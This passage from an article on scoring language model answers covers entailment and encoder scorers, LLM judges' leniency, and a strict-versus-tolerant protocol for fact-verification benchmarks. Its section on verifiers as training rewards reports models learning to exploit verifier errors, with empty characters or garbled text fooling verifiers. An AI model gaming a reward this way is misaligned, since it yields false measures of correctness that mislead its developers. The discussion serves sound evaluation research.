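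Training the encoder on the full dataset took about 20 GPU hours, though a tenth of the data was enough for multiple choice and mathematics. The encoder judges one output in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor, so FEVER's test set of 19,998 claims would take a little over an hour. Nobody has yet tested it on verdict labels, and the main tests were all in English.

Calling the encoder only when the search pattern finds nothing saves time, but it raised accuracy on the passage tasks only from 73.0% to 75.2%, compared with 89.2% for the encoder alone. The gain was small because most of the pattern's errors occur when it does extract something. Calling the encoder on every output that scored 0 would catch those errors as well.

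### Entailment plus a word match

Balamurali and Cheng's own scorer uses a ready-made model for natural language inference, so it needs question-answering data only to set two weights. The premise is the question with the model's answer, and the statement is the question with the reference answer. The scorer combines the probability of entailment, e, with a flag l that is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the answer and 0 if it doesn't:

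z = w₁e + w₂l, and P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where the e in the second formula is the usual mathematical constant. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from a regression on 5,000 HotpotQA questions. An answer counts as correct if the probability is above 0.5.

The test used 3,000 answers by five language models to questions from five datasets, and three people voted on each answer. The second column is the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

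| Scorer | Agreement with people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% | 0.07 |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, restricted to 1 or 0 | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| Entailment alone | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| Entailment plus word match | 84.5% | 0.66 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 89.9%, but its detailed results give 84.5%. The model leads GPT-4o by less than a point, which is best treated as a tie, though that is still impressive for a model that runs on ordinary hardware.

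Entailment works in one direction only, like Bulian and colleagues' test of equivalence, so an answer may be more detailed than the reference but not less. The word match is cruder because it sets the flag whenever "gravity" appears, even in "It was not gravity" or in an answer that lists gravity among several guesses. Balamurali and Cheng report that their scorer still misses subtleties such as partly correct answers and answers with several steps. Medical exam questions were hard for every scorer they tried, and even the better ones agreed with people only 65% to 74% of the time.

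### Language models as judges

The most accurate replacement is usually a large language model that compares the answer with the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The model under test writes its own answer to a question, with no options to choose from. A second model then receives the question, the reference and the answer, and checks whether the answer means the same as the reference.

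A matcher compares an answer with a reference, while a judge without a reference has to work out whether the answer is right. On hard MATH problems, where a program can check answers, DeepSeek V3's agreement with the program was 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 as a judge without a reference. These figures are Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, recent matchers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. When strong judges without a reference made a mistake, more than 80% of the time it was accepting a wrong answer.

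Testing 17 models with matching cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, because models write less when they have no options to work through. The main limit is that matching needs questions with one right answer. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions because they were too vague without the options or had several good answers. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving several answers at once.

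In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people judge 1,288 answers from eight models to 161 questions whose answers mostly come from a passage. The average correlation with their judgments was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best model judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. That judge's accuracy varied with the kind of answer.

| Answer type | Answers | Correlation with people |
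|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 0.35 |

The sixteen dates come from only two questions, so the perfect score on dates means little. The jobs come from only nine questions, but the examples make the reason for the trouble clear. One question asks what profession two people shared, and the reference answer is "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human judge rejected this answer, but Qwen accepted it.

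Ho and colleagues found almost no evidence that judges favour their own answers. They also found that using the judge only on answers that fail exact match gives nearly the same scores as using it on every answer. This saves money, and the answers that exact match accepts can be checked without a judge.

### Leniency towards vague, long and evasive answers

The list of professions is typical, since judges tend to accept partly right answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) measured this with thirteen judges from that time and 400 trivia questions. The two best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, rejected at least 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% and 23%, respectively, of those that people had marked wrong for being incomplete.

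The team's example question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, and the incomplete answer says "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Many readers would accept that, so part of the gap is a difference in standards. The judges' results are harder to excuse for the group that includes replies like "I'm sorry but I do not know". The two judges caught 20% and 40% of these outputs, though there were only a handful. The 2023 judges showed the same leniency towards padding with InstructGPT's invented details.

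Percentage agreement can hide a judge's leniency. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts every answer, the judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers, but Scott's π is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Thakur and colleagues found judges with more than 90% agreement whose scores differed from the human scores by over 10 points. The problem grows as models improve, because a judge that accepts everything then agrees with people more often.

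A judge model can also give almost every answer the same verdict. Jo and colleagues gave five models the same grading prompt and the same answers by Qwen3-32B to trivia questions. The measured accuracy was 48% to 50% with three of the judges, 3.1% with Qwen3-32B judging its own answers, and 93.9% with DeepSeek's Llama-based model. When people read samples of 100 answers, they found that Qwen3-32B had rejected 43 of 51 correct answers and the Llama-based model had accepted 64 of 70 wrong ones.

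A few dummy answers would quickly expose an unreliable judge model. Thakur and colleagues tested judge models by submitting the reference answer, a repeat of the question, and the single words "Yes" and "Sure" as answers. Some judges accepted many of the one-word answers, and some rejected the reference answer. Anyone adopting a judge can run the same test and add an empty answer and a refusal.

### When the judge decides the claim instead of reading the verdict

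In fact verification, a judge that sees the claim, the evidence and the model's reply has enough information to check the claim itself. It may then accept replies that agree with its own verdict and reject those that don't. Scores would depend more on the judge's verdicts than on the benchmark's labels, and models that tend to agree with the judge would score higher. These errors would be hard to notice because the judge would usually be right.

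Chandak and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek V3 fell from 0.98 to 0.72 when the only change was that the model judged answers without a reference. Judging without a reference also makes the verdict depend more on the wording of the question. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this with 25 judge models, asking, for instance, "Is this statement factually correct?" and then "Is the following statement accurate?" about the same statement, with no reference. On average, rewording the prompt reduced agreement between a judge's verdicts by 5.7 percentage points more than repeating the same prompt did. For ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, the difference was 18.1 points.

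The way to prevent this is to withhold what the judge doesn't need. It has to know which verdict the reply states, and for that it needs neither the claim nor the evidence nor the reference label. A suitable prompt would be:

> Below is another system's reply to a fact-checking task. Which verdict does it state: SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO? Answer NONE if it states no verdict or more than one. Do not consider whether the verdict is right.

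A program then compares the judge's answer with the reference label by exact match. The language model is used only for reading, and correctness still depends on the benchmark's labels.

Two results suggest that judges can do without the context. Ho and colleagues' three judges all agreed better with people when they didn't see the passage, and Qwen's correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' encoder lost only 0.4 points on multiple choice when they removed the question. (It lost 5 points on answers from passages, where the question helps to show what the answer means.)

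Withholding the claim from the judge isn't a complete safeguard, because replies often repeat it, and xFinder solved some of the questions that it was only meant to read. One can test for this directly by writing a hundred replies that state an obviously wrong verdict, such as "My verdict on the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai is SUPPORTS." The judge should return SUPPORTS, because that is the verdict in the reply. If it returns REFUTES, it has decided the claim for itself. The share of replies that it "corrects" in this way measures the problem and should be close to zero.

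This prompt will also return NONE for a reply like "Fiji's largest island is Viti Levu", which implies a verdict without stating one. Crediting such replies would require the judge to reason about the claim again. It is better to count them as invalid and ask for an explicit verdict in the tested model's prompt.

### When the scorer becomes a training reward

Developers also use these scorers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers many questions, a program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The verifier's errors therefore affect what the model learns as well as how it scores.

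*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) measured the errors of three rule-based verifiers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers also rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, such as "180 minutes" where the reference was "3 hours". These wrong rejections were more common for stronger models and harder questions. On a set of general science questions, one widely used verifier rejected 53% of the correct answers.

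Training with a rule-based verifier still raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. Adding a small language model to recheck every answer the rules had rejected raised the average to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. False rejections had therefore reduced the gain by about 2 points out of 16.

False acceptances did more harm. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small verifier to recognise correct answers better, and it did so in ordinary tests. But when they used it to train another model, that model found patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the reward diverged from true correctness at about step 450. The trained model's best average was 55.6%, lower than with the less accurate verifier. When the team tested such tricks directly, even empty characters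 or garbled text fooled every verifier that writes out its reasoning. Verifiers that return a judgement directly were much harder to fool.

More recent work supports this. The review describes a judge for MATH answers that led to collapse in five of ten training runs. Empty outputs made up 88% of the judge's false acceptances. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that one language model's reward rose while its correctness fell. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where the right reward was known exactly, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply for verifiers that accept too much as for those that reject too much.

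Rejecting a correct answer because of its form does less harm in training than accepting a wrong one, because the model can still earn the reward by learning the accepted form, whereas a verifier that accepts wrong answers rewards the model for producing more of them. A strict match on three labels is therefore a fairly safe reward for format, since a model soon learns to write only the label, such as REFUTES. However, it also rewards lucky guesses and teaches the model to repeat any mistakes in the reference labels.

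Benchmarks face a milder version of this pressure, because developers choose among models by their scores. A judge that grades ordinary answers well can still be easy to fool, so its accuracy on those answers alone doesn't justify dropping exact match.

### A protocol for a three-label benchmark

A workable compromise for a benchmark like FEVER is to report both a strict and a tolerant score, and to have people check the outputs where the two scores differ.

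1. Before the test, fix the prompt, the definitions of the labels, the synonym list and the instructions for any judge.
2. Save every output as the model wrote it. Compute the strict score by comparing the whole output with the reference label, and count invalid outputs as wrong.
3. Report the invalid rate, the share of outputs that are not exactly a permitted label.
4. Compute the tolerant score. Apply the synonym list, then accept a label with an explanation if only one reading is possible, as Chen and Li's lenient parser does. A judge that never sees the claim can read what remains.
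5. Publish a confusion table of the tolerant verdicts against the reference labels.
6. For each model, have people read the invalid outputs, or a random hundred if there are many, and note which verdict each one states. They shouldn't see the model's name, the reference label or the tolerant verdict.

Suppose two models, X and Y, judge 900 claims, 300 for each label.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
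| Strict score | 693 (77.0%) | 635 (70.6%) |
| Invalid outputs | 9 (1.0%) | 144 (16.0%) |
| Tolerant score | 697 (77.4%) | 734 (81.6%) |
| Score after people read the invalid outputs | 697 (77.4%) | 732 (81.3%) |

X leads by 6.4 points under strict scoring, but this lead is unreliable because Y's invalid rate means its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70.6% to 86.6%. Under tolerant scoring, Y leads by 4.1 points, and the human check confirms this with a lead of 3.9. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the claims, the margin of error is 2.9 points, so Y's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

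People had to read only 153 outputs, because a strictly valid output is just a label and needs no interpretation. For Y, they confirmed 95 of the 99 invalid outputs that the tolerant scorer had marked correct, and found 2 correct ones it had missed. So 97 of Y's 144 invalid outputs (67%) gave the correct verdict, compared with 84% of its valid ones. Y evidently gave long-winded answers more often on hard claims, and excluding its invalid outputs would have overstated its accuracy.

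The confusion table for Y shows what kind of mistakes it makes.

| Reference label | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO | Still invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 262 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| REFUTES | 14 | 252 | 26 | 8 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 48 | 26 | 220 | 6 |

Y gave the opposite of the right verdict only 24 times. Its main weakness was giving a definite verdict on 74 claims that the evidence doesn't settle, perhaps because it relied on information from its training. Someone who needs cautious verdicts might prefer X if it made fewer of these errors, even though X is less accurate overall.

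The score to report first depends on the use. If a program files bare labels in a database, exact match should come first, because Y fails 16% of the time until someone changes the prompt or adds a parser. If the aim is to compare how well the two models judge evidence, the score after the human check should come first. When the models are close, it is also worth having people re-examine the reference labels for claims on which they disagree. Publishing the saved outputs lets other researchers apply their own parser without running the models again.
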